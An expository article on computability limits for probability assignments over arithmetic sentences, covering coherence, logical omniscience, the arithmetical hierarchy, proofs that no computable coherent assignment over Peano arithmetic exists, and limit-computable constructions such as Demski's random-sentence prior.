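# Computability requirements for probability assignments over mathematical sentences

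## What does it mean to give a mathematical sentence a probability, and to compute it?

A probability assignment over mathematical sentences is a function P that gives every sentence of a formal language a number from 0 to 1, expressing how confident a reasoner is, or ought to be, that the sentence is true. Logicians have studied such functions since the 1950s. The functions also matter to computability theory, which studies what functions an algorithm can calculate, and to the philosophy of probability, which studies what makes a degree of confidence reasonable. Most of the difficulty comes from requiring P to be both reasonable and computable, because some conditions that seem reasonable are met only by functions that no algorithm can calculate, and a few only by functions that no algorithm can even approximate.

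*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) starts with the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. But the digit is not random, since it has a fixed value that a known algorithm would produce given enough computing power. The figure of 1/10 doesn't rest on a theorem either, because nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run. Mathematicians routinely reason like this. Before trying any divisors, they guess that a large number N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, because that is roughly the share of primes among numbers of its size.

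Uncertainty about a mathematical sentence differs from uncertainty about a coin toss. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer running a program that the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because a hidden coin toss determined the input, and looking at the coin settles this uncertainty. An observer who also knows the input may still be unsure of the output because working through the program takes too long. This is usually called logical uncertainty, and thinking settles it without any new observation of the world.

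### Sentences, proofs and completions

To ask which probabilities an algorithm can compute, we first need a precisely defined set of sentences. The usual choice is the sentences in the language of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. These sentences are built from zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with logical symbols that include the quantifiers "for all x" and "there is an x". A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. A program can therefore list every theorem of PA by going through all finite lists of sentences and keeping those that pass the check. But no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it has a proof.

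PA can express claims about programs, and whenever a program halts, the record of its steps can serve as a proof of what it printed. So either "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" or its negation is already a theorem, depending on what the digit is, even though nobody has written out the proof.

Other sentences are beyond the reach of proof altogether. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent theory of this kind leaves some sentences undecided, with neither a proof nor a refutation. The standard example is the sentence that PA is consistent, or Con for short, which says that no proof from the axioms ends in a contradiction. (Here and below, the axioms of PA count as true of the natural numbers, as nearly everyone believes.)

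A completion of PA is a consistent set of sentences that contains the axioms and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. PA has many completions because it leaves some sentences undecided. One completion consists of exactly the sentences true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. Others describe non-standard models, which satisfy all the axioms but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Con is false in some of these models. The "proof of a contradiction" in such a model has one of the extra elements as its code, and corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down.

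### Coherence

The oldest demand on P is that it respect logic. The definition in Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), *Inductive Coherence*, has two clauses. An assignment P is coherent with respect to PA if

1. P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem of PA;
2. P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever ¬(φ ∧ ψ) is a theorem of PA.

The other familiar rules follow. PA proves that φ and ¬φ exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(¬φ) = P(φ ∨ ¬φ), which is 1 because φ ∨ ¬φ is a theorem. Hence P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ). It also follows that a sentence is never more probable than one it provably implies. If φ → ψ is a theorem, then φ and ¬ψ exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) = P(φ ∨ ¬ψ) ≤ 1, and therefore P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

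A coherent assignment, meaning a function that satisfies both clauses, is the same thing as a probability measure over completions. This result goes back to Gaifman (1964), *Concerning measures in first order calculi*. The measure spreads a total weight of 1 over all the consistent ways to settle every question, and P(φ) is the weight of the completions that contain φ.

Suppose Con is the sentence that PA is consistent, and Con2 is the sentence that PA with Con added as an axiom is consistent. PA decides neither sentence, but it proves that Con2 implies Con, so its completions fall into three groups. Suppose those that contain both sentences get weight 0.6, those with Con but not Con2 get 0.3, and those with neither get 0.1. Then P(Con) = 0.9, P(Con2) = 0.6 and P(Con ∧ ¬Con2) = 0.3. A reasoner who comes to accept Con rules out the last group and rescales the other weights, which raises the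 probability of Con2 to 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Each group still contains infinitely many completions that differ on other sentences, so a full assignment has to keep dividing each group's weight without end.

One direction of Gaifman's result is easy. A completion drawn at random according to the weights is sure to contain every theorem, which gives the first clause, and can never contain two sentences that provably exclude each other, which gives the second. For the other direction, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from a coherent P and give the set of completions containing φ the weight P(φ). Some weight could be lost in going from finitely many sentences to infinitely many. The compactness theorem of first-order logic rules this out, because if no completion contains every sentence of an infinite list, then finitely many sentences of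 the list already contradict one another, and their conjunction has probability 0. A standard theorem of measure theory then extends the weights to every set of completions needed.

The result also connects sentences with textbook probability. Gaifman and Snir (1982) point out in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* that people describe events in language, while Kolmogorov's framework treats events as sets. Here each sentence corresponds to the set of completions in which it holds.

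Coherence fixes the probability of every decided sentence but allows almost any probability for an undecided one. A coherent P may give Con probability 0.9, 0.001, or 0. For PA, Yuan describes the uncertainty that a coherent P can express as uncertainty about which model is the "true" natural numbers. The digits of π are the same in every model, so a coherent P cannot express uncertainty about them.

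### Logical omniscience

The standard objection to coherence is that it requires certainty about every theorem, however long its shortest proof, because the first clause makes no exception for theorems that nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues give a compact version of the argument in *Logical Induction*. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. Then φ is provable, and a provable sentence follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. By the rule about implication, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* traces recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950, who proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited resources.

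In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician L. J. Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person must compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that could take the cost of thinking into account.

The main obstacle to dropping the first clause is the Dutch book argument, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. According to this argument, a reasoner whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Someone who gives φ probability 1/10 will sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if φ is true. If φ is a theorem, the seller loses ninety cents in every consistent state of affairs. But the bookmaker can plan this only by knowing the digit. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the bookmaker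 needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Losing to someone who has done a longer calculation does not look like a failure of rationality, so the argument is much less persuasive against a reasoner with limited time than against one without that limit.

Hacking (1967), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, responded to Savage by weakening the rules of probability. One way to do this is to require P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) only once the reasoner has proved that φ implies ψ. This removes the absurd demand that reasoners respect implications they haven't proved. But Garrabrant and colleagues object that it also removes most of the guidance, because nothing then determines what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is when one wants them.

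Another solution is to keep coherence as a standard for the end point of reasoning. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues read a coherent assignment as the state that a reasoner would reach after thinking forever, having proved everything provable and given consistent probabilities to the rest. A finite reasoner should then move toward such a state. Whether it can depends on what an algorithm can do.

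### The ladder of computability

In Mercier and colleagues' reconstruction, Hilary Putnam required an inductive logic to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are in some sense accessible. Accessibility comes in degrees, which logicians measure by counting quantifiers.

A program can check some claims, such as "y and y + 2 are both prime", by a finite search once the values of the variables are fixed. A Σ1 sentence puts "there is an x" in front of such a claim. For example, "this program halts" means that there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. A Π1 sentence puts "for all x" in front, as in Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. A Π2 sentence puts "for all x there is a y" in front, as in the twin prime conjecture that beyond every x there is a y with y and y + 2 both prime. The negation of the twin prime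 conjecture is Σ2: there is an x such that, for all larger y, y and y + 2 are not both prime. Higher classes add further alternations of "for all" and "there is". A true Σ1 sentence is always provable, because the number that makes it true, together with the check, amounts to a proof. Some true Π1 sentences, such as Con, are undecided.

The same labels classify sets and functions by the formulas that describe them. A set is Σ1 if a program can list its members, and Π1 if a program can list its non-members. If a set is both, a program can decide whether any given item belongs to it. Classifying probability assignments in the same way arranges them in a hierarchy.

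The weakest requirement is that the assignment P be computable. Because probabilities may be irrational, this means that one algorithm, given any sentence φ and a desired precision, returns P(φ) to that precision. The function that gives every sentence probability 1/2 is computable, but it is useless and violates the first clause of coherence at every theorem.

A slightly higher level consists of assignments that an algorithm can approximate from one side. One example gives every theorem 1 and every other sentence 0. The algorithm starts each sentence at 0, searches for a proof, and changes the value to 1 if it finds one, so its current value is always a lower bound. The assignment that gives refutable sentences 0 and all others 1 can be approximated from above in the same way. Neither assignment is coherent, since the first gives both Con and its negation 0 and the second gives both 1. Any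 coherent assignment that can be approximated from one side is computable. Because P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), subtracting a lower bound for ¬φ from 1 gives an upper bound for φ, and the algorithm can run until the upper and lower bounds for φ are close enough.

The next level contains the limit-computable assignments, for which an algorithm produces successive guesses that converge to each probability, with no known bound on the error at any stage. One example comes from a completion of PA. The construction goes through all sentences in a fixed order and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. No algorithm can always tell whether a refutation exists, but an algorithm can assume that there is none, keep searching, and revise its choice, along with the later ones that depend on it, if it finds a refutation. Each choice changes only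 finitely often. The function that gives 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the others is coherent, because it puts all the weight on one completion. Mercier and colleagues trace the construction to Solomon Feferman's work of 1960. A halting oracle, an imagined device that answers whether any given program halts, would settle each question about refutations at once. What can be computed with such a device is exactly what is limit-computable, and this level is called Δ2.

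An assignment is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic, with any finite number of alternating quantifiers, describes it. One example is the function that assigns 1 to every true sentence with at most three alternating blocks of quantifiers and 0 to every other sentence. It is definable because arithmetic can define truth for sentences with any fixed number of alternations. But no computable sequence of guesses converges to it, because a halting oracle could then compute it, and a halting oracle cannot decide which Σ2 sentences are true.

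Without the limit of three, the function gives 1 to every sentence true in the standard model and 0 to every false one. This assignment is coherent, but by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula defines it. If a formula True(x) did, one could construct a sentence equivalent to the claim that True does not hold of that same sentence, and it would be true exactly if it were false. Gaifman and Snir accept this limitation. They interpret arithmetic in the standard model throughout, so every arithmetical truth has probability 1, and they allow uncertainty only about additional empirical predicates.

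### The probabilities now and the probabilities in the limit

Much confusion comes from conflating an algorithm's successive estimates with their limit. Suppose that an algorithm takes a number n and a sentence φ and returns a rational number P_n(φ), its estimate of the probability of φ after n stages of work. If the estimates for each sentence converge, they define another assignment, P∞, where P∞(φ) is the limit of P_n(φ) as n grows. Every P_n is computable, since one can run the algorithm for n stages. P∞ is limit-computable, but the set-up does not guarantee that it is computable.

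The abstract of *Logical Induction* describes a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to every logical statement. Mercier and colleagues conclude that no Turing machine can compute a logically omniscient assignment over arithmetic. These claims are compatible because the first concerns the sequence of assignments P_1, P_2 and so on, while the second would apply to the limit of that sequence.

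At an early stage, P_n may give probability 1/10 to the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. A coherent P∞ gives that claim probability 0 or 1, so uncertainty about the digit disappears in the limit, but uncertainty about Con can remain in P∞.

A guarantee about P∞ may be of little use to anyone who has to use P_n. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out that an algorithm could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. For example, if a program can print only one number on input 7, the algorithm might give probability 1 to both "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" until the run finishes.

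### Starting from the ideal or from the algorithm

Authors have approached the problem from two opposite directions. A top-down definition specifies the ideal assignment before, and independently of, any algorithm for it. Hutter and colleagues take this approach in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). They ask what probabilities other sentences should have when some sentences have already been given theirs, and build on Gaifman's conditions to answer. A top-down definition makes clear what the assignment is, but there may be no algorithm that even approximates it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that the assignment of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation.

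A constructive approach supplies an explicit algorithm and then proves what properties its probabilities have. Logical induction belongs here, though the fit is a little rough because Garrabrant and colleagues state a criterion before they construct the algorithm. The criterion requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy with bounded risk can make unlimited gains against the sequence P_n. P∞ is defined only as the limit of that sequence. Of the seventeen desiderata the paper collects from the literature, the algorithm was designed to satisfy two, computability and resistance to such betting strategies, and ten more follow as theorems. A constructive approach always gives something that can be computed, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit is an assignment anyone would have chosen.

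Five properties serve as tests for both approaches. The first is coherence, defined above. The second, non-dogmatism, requires that only refutable sentences get probability 0 and only provable sentences get probability 1. The third, the Gaifman condition, requires that the probability of "for all x, ψ(x)" be the limit, as n grows, of the probability of the conjunction ψ(0) ∧ ... ∧ ψ(n). These three are conditions on a single assignment, so for an algorithm that improves its estimates, it is natural to impose them on P∞.

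Calibration and learning concern the intermediate estimates P_n. An assignment is calibrated if, among the sentences to which it gives probability about p, a share of about p turn out true. A reasoner whose 30% claims come true 80% of the time is badly calibrated. Learning means that the P_n come to reflect patterns among sentences before proofs are found. For example, if remote digits of π are hard to predict, the probability of "this digit is a 7" would settle near 1/10 before the digit is computed.

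## Can a computable assignment be coherent?

No computable assignment is coherent over PA. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues say this is because a coherent assignment must be certain of the output of every computation that halts. That requirement alone doesn't prove the result, since the function that gives every sentence probability 1 meets it and is computable. The difficulty is that a coherent assignment must also give refutable sentences probability 0.

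### A sentence about its own probability

Suppose that P is coherent over PA and that an algorithm A computes it.

Consider a program D that makes A's estimate wrong. D first constructs the sentence "D prints 1", which we call G. It can do this because the recursion theorem lets a program obtain a copy of its own text. D then runs A on G with precision 1/8 and prints 1 if the estimate is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. PA therefore proves that G is equivalent to the claim that A's estimate of P(G) is below 1/2.

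Since A always halts, D halts too, and PA can prove what D prints. There are two cases.

- The estimate is below 1/2. Then D prints 1 and G is a theorem, so coherence requires P(G) = 1. But P(G) is within 1/8 of the estimate, so it is less than 5/8.
- The estimate is 1/2 or more. Then D prints 0 and PA refutes G, so coherence requires P(G) = 0. But P(G) is at least 3/8.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so A does not compute P. The proof also works with a coarser precision than 1/8, because in either case the estimate misses the value that coherence requires by at least 1/2. No algorithm can therefore stay within even 0.49 of a coherent assignment on every sentence. Giving every sentence probability 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, and no algorithm has a better worst case.

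The proof uses the second clause of coherence only to conclude that refutable sentences get probability 0, so relaxing additivity for undecided sentences would not block the proof. The proof does depend on A giving one final answer for each precision. If an algorithm revises its estimates, the corresponding sentences refer to the estimate at a particular stage and are less of a problem.

### From probabilities to a completion

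A second argument applies to every coherent assignment P, computable or not. It shows that anyone who could look up the values of P could use them to construct a completion of PA.

One can list all sentences and go through them in order, choosing either the sentence or its negation so that the conjunction of all choices so far has positive probability. This is always possible. If χ is the conjunction so far and φ is the next sentence, then P(χ) = P(χ ∧ φ) + P(χ ∧ ¬φ), and two numbers with a positive sum cannot both be 0.

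In the earlier example, P(Con) = 0.9, P(Con2) = 0.6 and Con2 provably implies Con. After choosing Con, one may choose either Con2 or ¬Con2, since their conjunctions with Con have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. After choosing ¬Con, which has probability 0.1, one has to choose ¬Con2. The rule applies to the whole conjunction because ¬Con and Con2 each have positive probability but their conjunction has probability 0.

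An algorithm cannot always tell whether a real number is exactly 0, however many digits it computes. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, avoid this difficulty by letting the probability shrink by at most a factor of four at each choice. Suppose that χ has probability at least 4^−n. Then one of its two continuations has probability at least half of 4^−n. The algorithm estimates both probabilities to within an eighth of 4^−n and chooses the continuation with the larger estimate. Even in the worst case, that continuation has probability at least 4^−(n+1).

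The chosen sentences form a completion of PA. They include every axiom, because the negation of an axiom has probability 0. They are also consistent, because a contradiction would involve only finitely many of them, and PA would then refute a conjunction that has positive probability. If P were computable, this completion would be too. The function that gives 1 to its sentences and 0 to all others would then be computable and coherent, but no such function exists, by the earlier argument using the program D.

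Mercier and colleagues present this argument as Theorem 6 of their June 2026 preprint, which covers more than computable assignments. The theorem states that no coherent assignment is Σ1 or Π1, meaning that no algorithm approaches its probabilities from below or from above. They had hoped for such an assignment, because a lower bound would still let a reasoner say that the probability is "at least" some number.

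A coherent assignment that can be approximated from one side is computable, because a lower bound on P(¬φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ). For example, lower bounds of 0.58 for φ and 0.41 for ¬φ place P(φ) between 0.58 and 0.59.

The printed proof of Theorem 6 needs two small repairs. First, it always uses the leftmost continuation with positive probability, which an algorithm may be unable to identify. Any continuation that the algorithm finds to have positive probability can be used instead. Second, the proof moves from a completion being computable from a Σ1 assignment to the completion itself being Σ1. This does not follow in general. For example, the set of programs that never halt is computable from the set of programs that halt, but no program can list it. The step is valid here because the rule for negations makes P computable.

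In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild argues that a norm cannot bind real agents if no computable agent can satisfy it. By this argument, people would have no duty to be coherent, though they could still try to approach coherence. Jennifer Carr, whom Lopez-Wild discusses, defends theories of ideal rationality, which describe what a reasoner without computational limits would believe. The theorem is compatible with both positions, since Carr accepts that real people cannot meet the ideal.

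### How much computing power coherence takes

Any coherent assignment yields a completion of PA, by the path argument, and any completion yields a coherent assignment with values 0 and 1. So computing a coherent assignment takes exactly as much power as computing a completion. Logicians say that an oracle with this much power has PA degree.

*The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) cites Dana Scott's 1962 theorem that a completion of PA can solve every problem in a large class. The typical problem is to find an infinite path through a tree. Suppose a program describes an infinite tree in which each node has at most two branches, left and right. Some branches go on forever and others die out, and no algorithm can always tell which. Someone at a node with an infinite continuation can choose a branch by checking whether the completion contains the sentence "at some level the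 left branch has died out and the right one has not".

If only the right branch is infinite, the sentence is provable, so the completion contains it. If only the left branch is infinite, PA refutes the sentence, because PA can check the finitely many levels before the right branch ends. If both are infinite, either direction works. Going right when the completion contains the sentence and left when it doesn't therefore always leads into an infinite branch.

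A completion can still be weaker than a halting oracle. This follows from the low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare published in 1972. Their method starts with the set of all completions and narrows it while going through every program that can consult a completion, settling whether each one halts. For each program, it checks whether some remaining completion would make the program run forever. A halting oracle can decide this, because if every remaining completion makes the program halt, a finite search can confirm it. If some completion would make the program run forever, the method keeps only the completions that do. Otherwise, it keeps the whole set, and the program halts with any completion in it.

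By compactness, at least one completion survives all the steps. A halting oracle can tell which programs that consult this completion will halt, so logicians call the completion low. A low completion cannot compute the halting oracle, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem for programs that consult the completion. Turing's proof that no program solves the ordinary halting problem also rules this out.

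Mercier and colleagues describe Δ2, the limit-computable level, as the best one can do. They are right about the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, but some coherent assignments at Δ2 require less computing power than others. A result of Scott and Stanley Tennenbaum, which Jockusch and Soare report in *Degrees of Members of Π⁰₁ Classes*, limits this saving: if a completion has exactly the computing power of some set that a program can list, it has the full power of the halting oracle.

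A coherent assignment can give every theorem of PA probability 1 without providing a way to tell which sentences are theorems. Telling which sentences are theorems is as hard as the halting problem, so a low completion cannot do it. A low completion gives probability 1 to every theorem but also to many unprovable sentences, and its values don't distinguish between them. Low completions are therefore a counterexample to one explanation of why coherence is uncomputable, the claim by Mercier and colleagues that an assignment that gives every theorem probability 1 "must have some means for determining theoremhood".

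A coherent assignment is at least as powerful as a halting oracle if it is also non-dogmatic, meaning that it gives probability 1 only to provable sentences. Given such a P and a sentence φ, one can search for a proof of φ while computing P(φ) more and more precisely. Either the search finds a proof, or some estimate shows that P(φ) is below 1 and hence that φ is not a theorem.

### Random bits

Coin tosses can sometimes produce what no deterministic algorithm can. Bienvenu and Porter note that a fair coin produces an uncomputable sequence of 0s and 1s with probability 1, because only countably many sequences are computable. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes a case closer to PA. No program can list a completion of a certain artificial theory, but choosing one axiom at random from each pair in a computable list gives a completion with probability 99%. PA has uncountably many completions,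 so one might hope to find one by chance.

No randomised algorithm can print a completion on every run, because the chance that a given sentence appears in its output would then be a coherent assignment, and one could compute it by trying all sequences of coin tosses up to a sufficient length. Excluding an algorithm that succeeds once in a thousand runs requires a different argument. In 1956 De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved that any single sequence a randomised algorithm produces with positive probability is computable. Their theorem isn't enough to exclude such an algorithm, because its successful runs might be spread over so many completions that each has probability 0.

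Jockusch and Soare proved in 1972 that a randomised algorithm has probability 0 of producing any completion of PA. Bienvenu and Porter give a proof, which they trace to Levin and Frank Stephan, that resembles running the program D against many predictions at once. For any randomised algorithm R that is supposed to print a completion, the proof constructs a program E that, on a given input, prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever. A completion contains either "E prints 1 on input y" or its negation, and it must be right about this sentence whenever E halts on y, because PA then proves or refutes it.

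E sets aside a block of inputs, say 16, and simulates R on all possible coin tosses. It waits until runs of R with a total probability of at least 1/8 have given answers for all 16 inputs without contradicting anything E has printed so far. E then picks an input from the block for which it has not yet printed a value. Some of the runs that gave answers predict a 1 there and the rest do not, so one of the two groups has probability at least 1/16. E prints the value that makes that group wrong and goes back to waiting.

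Each round eliminates runs with a total probability of at least 1/16, so there are at most 16 rounds, and 16 inputs are enough. The runs that then remain, which answer the whole block correctly, have a total probability of at most 1/8. A block of 32 inputs lowers the bound to 1/16, and so on. A completion has to be right about every block, so R prints one with probability 0. Bienvenu and Porter call the set of completions "deep" because the probability of getting even a beginning right falls to 0 at a computable rate as the beginning gets longer. Random bits do not help produce coherent probabilities either, because the path argument would turn those probabilities into a completion.

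Levin gives a sharper bound. Suppose a randomised algorithm tries to predict what a universal program, one that can run any other program, prints on each of the 2^n inputs that are n bits long. The chance that it is right on every input where the program halts is at most a constant multiple of 2^−n. A simple algorithm comes close to this bound. It guesses how many of the inputs make the program halt, runs the program on all of them in parallel until that many have halted, and fills in the other answers arbitrarily. Its guess is right with probability 1/(2^n + 1).

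Levin's larger aim is to exclude methods that are not algorithms at all. Gödel suggested in 1961 that mathematicians might keep recognising new axioms in a way no machine could imitate. Levin proves that every completion contains almost unlimited information about one particular sequence, which encodes which programs halt, and that neither computation nor coin tossing can increase the information one has about a given sequence. A low completion also contains this information, but no algorithm can extract it without further help. To extend the argument from algorithms and coin tossing to every physical process, Levin assumes what he calls the Independence Postulate, roughly that nothing one can locate in the physical world carries much information about a mathematically defined sequence. He says the postulate cannot be proved. His reply to Gödel depends on it, though his theorem about randomised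 algorithms does not.

### Weaker demands that an algorithm can meet

Coherence is relative to a set of axioms and rules, and for some choices a computable assignment can be coherent. The weakest natural choice is propositional logic, which covers only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". One coherent assignment treats every equation and every sentence that begins with a quantifier as an unanalysed unit, and independently gives each unit probability 1/2. The probability of a compound sentence is the share of rows in its truth table that make it true. "Goldbach's conjecture or the twin prime conjecture" gets 3/4, and "Goldbach's conjecture or its negation" gets 1. But "1 + 1 = 2" and "every number equals itself" each get only 1/2, because the assignment ignores what is inside a unit.

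An algorithm can do much better for a decidable theory, meaning that some algorithm determines whether any given sentence is a theorem. It starts with a weight of 1 and goes through the sentences in order. At each sentence φ, it checks whether φ and ¬φ are each consistent with the theory and the choices made so far. If both are, it splits the weight equally between them, and if only one is, it gives that one all the weight. The probability of the nth sentence is the total weight of the branches that accept it, of which there are at most 2^n.

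This assignment is computable and coherent over the theory. It is also non-dogmatic, because the nth sentence gets probability at least 2^−n unless the theory refutes it. For PA, the consistency test is the only step that is not computable. A halting oracle could carry it out, so the resulting assignment is limit-computable.

The theory determines how much uncertainty such an assignment can express. Presburger arithmetic, which describes the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication, is decidable and complete, so its only coherent assignment gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. The theory of dense orderings with at least two elements allows more uncertainty. Its axioms require a third element between any two, but they don't determine whether there is a first or a last element. The theory therefore has four completions, one for each combination of these possibilities, and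 giving each a weight of 1/4 yields a computable coherent assignment.

A theory need not be decidable to have a computable coherent assignment. Pure first-order logic in the language of arithmetic, with no axioms about numbers, is an example. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which sentences are its theorems. But consider a structure whose only element is 0, so that the successor of 0 is 0 and all sums and products are 0. Every equation is true in this structure, and "for all x" and "there is an x" each require checking only one element, so an algorithm can determine whether a given sentence is true there. Assigning 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the others is therefore computable, and it is coherent over pure logic because the theorems of pure logic hold in every structure.

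But this assignment is dogmatic, because it gives probability 1 to the sentence 0 = 1, which pure logic does not prove. Mixing in other finite structures makes it less extreme. For example, the one-element structure could get weight 1/2, arithmetic modulo 2 weight 1/4, arithmetic modulo 3 weight 1/8, and so on. The sentence 1 + 1 = 0 holds only in the first two, so it gets probability 3/4. An algorithm can compute any sentence's probability to within 2^−k by checking the first k structures. But every sentence that holds only in infinite structures still gets probability 0.

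No cleverer choice of structures can remove the dogmatism altogether. Robinson's arithmetic is a weak theory of the natural numbers with just seven axioms:

1. 0 is not a successor.
2. Different numbers have different successors.
3. Every number except 0 is a successor.
4. x + 0 = x.
5. x + (the successor of y) = the successor of (x + y).
6. x · 0 = 0.
7. x · (the successor of y) = x · y + x.

Let Q be the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson's arithmetic. This theory is too weak to prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers, but it can verify the output of every computation that halts.

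If a computable P is coherent over pure logic, then P(Q) = 0. Suppose instead that P(Q) is positive, and let P_Q(φ) = P(φ ∧ Q)/P(Q). This new assignment is computable, because an algorithm can divide one computable number by another that isn't 0. It is also coherent over Robinson's arithmetic. If the axioms prove φ, then pure logic proves that Q implies φ, so P(φ ∧ Q) = P(Q) and P_Q(φ) = 1. Additivity carries over in the same way. Running the program D against P_Q then leads to the same contradiction as at the beginning of this section, because Robinson's arithmetic can verify what D prints.

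Bienvenu and Porter use the path argument to prove a more general lemma. If a computable measure gives an effectively closed set a positive, computable weight, then the set has a computable member. A set is effectively closed if a program can rule out each non-member from a finite beginning. The completions of Robinson's arithmetic form an effectively closed set, and their weight is P(Q), the probability of a single sentence. PA has infinitely many axioms, so an algorithm might be able to compute only upper bounds on the weight of its completions. But every completion of PA contains Q, so that weight is at most P(Q), which is 0.

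Every computable assignment that is coherent over pure logic gives Q probability 0. Pure logic does not refute Q, so no such assignment is non-dogmatic. Each one also gives probability 1 to ¬Q, which is false because the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers. In all the finite structures above, only the first axiom fails. An assignment could instead give positive probability to the negations of several axioms, but the probabilities of the seven negations must add up to at least 1, so at least one axiom has a probability of 6/7 or less.

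## Can a computation converge on coherent probabilities?

An algorithm can converge on coherent probabilities if it may keep revising its estimates P_n(φ). Several constructions have a coherent limit P∞. In the simplest, the limit assigns every sentence probability 0 or 1. In the more elaborate ones, it assigns probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to the sentences PA does not decide.

### Completing the axioms one sentence at a time

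The limit-computable completion described earlier comes from the Lindenbaum construction, which goes through a list of sentences φ1, φ2, φ3, ... and accepts each one unless a refutation exists. At stage n, an algorithm can make these choices using only the refutations it finds in n steps.

Suppose a program R runs for a billion steps and then prints 1. Let φ1 be "R prints 0" and φ2 be "R prints 1". The algorithm first accepts φ1 and then has to accept ¬φ2, because PA quickly proves that R does not print both. When the search gets through the billion steps, it finds the refutation of φ1, and the algorithm reverses both choices.

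Such reversals eventually stop. If we write 1 for each accepted sentence and 0 for each accepted negation, the choices for the first k sentences form a k-digit binary number. As long as the earlier digits stay the same, a digit can change only from 1 to 0. Every reversal therefore makes the number smaller, so there can be at most 2^k − 1 reversals.

The limit is a completion of PA, but it contains falsehoods. For example, if ¬Con comes before Con in the list, the construction accepts ¬Con because PA cannot refute it. Putting Con first would still leave other falsehoods in the limit, since by Tarski's theorem no list of all arithmetical truths is limit-computable.

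An assignment that puts all its weight on one completion also cannot be changed by conditioning, because every sentence has probability 0 or 1 and conditioning on a sentence of probability 1 changes nothing. Mercier and colleagues therefore add predicates for empirical claims to the language and run the construction several times from different starting points. One run might begin with "object 3 is white and object 5 is not", and another with the reverse. They then average the resulting completions with positive rational weights that add up to 1. The average is coherent, limit-computable and open to change by conditioning, which gives their Theorem 5, that coherent assignments exist at the level Δ2.

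The same method turns the earlier example of Con and Con2 into a full assignment. Three runs start from Con ∧ Con2, Con ∧ ¬Con2 and ¬Con, and the completions they produce get weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But new information can change the probabilities in a mixture of three completions at most twice, because each change must eliminate at least one completion. Any finite mixture is also dogmatic. Adding finitely many axioms to PA never settles every sentence, so for any m there are m + 1 mutually exclusive sentences that are each consistent with PA. A mixture of m completions cannot contain them all, so it gives at least one of them probability 0.

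The previous section described a method that splits the weight at every undecided sentence. With a halting oracle, this method works for PA, but the probability it gives to a sentence depends on the sentence's position in an arbitrary list. An infinite mixture avoids this dependence.

### Drawing sentences at random

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) replaces the fixed list with a random one in which short sentences tend to come early. A simple grammar generates each sentence by choosing its symbols at random, so every sentence has a positive chance of appearing, though long sentences have a small one. The process draws sentences from this grammar endlessly, keeping each one unless it contradicts those already kept. P(φ) is the probability that the process eventually keeps φ. Demski starts from pure logic, but the process can also start with the axioms of PA.

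Suppose the grammar can produce only four sentences: Con with probability 0.60, ¬Con with 0.20, Con2 with 0.15 and ¬Con2 with 0.05. PA proves that Con2 implies Con, so the process can never keep both Con2 and ¬Con.

If the process draws Con first, it discards every later ¬Con and keeps whichever of Con2 and ¬Con2 it draws first. Their weights are 0.15 and 0.05, so it keeps Con2 with probability 3/4. If it draws ¬Con first, it must end with ¬Con2, and if it draws Con2 first, it must end with Con. If it draws ¬Con2 first, both Con and ¬Con are still possible, and it keeps Con with probability 3/4.

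| First draw | Chance | Ends with Con, Con2 | Ends with Con, ¬Con2 | Ends with ¬Con, ¬Con2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| ¬Con | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Con2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬Con2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 |
| Total | 1 | 0.60 | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |

Hence P(Con) = 0.7875 and P(Con2) = 0.60. P(Con) is higher than the 0.75 implied by the weights of Con and ¬Con alone, because drawing Con2 also settles Con.

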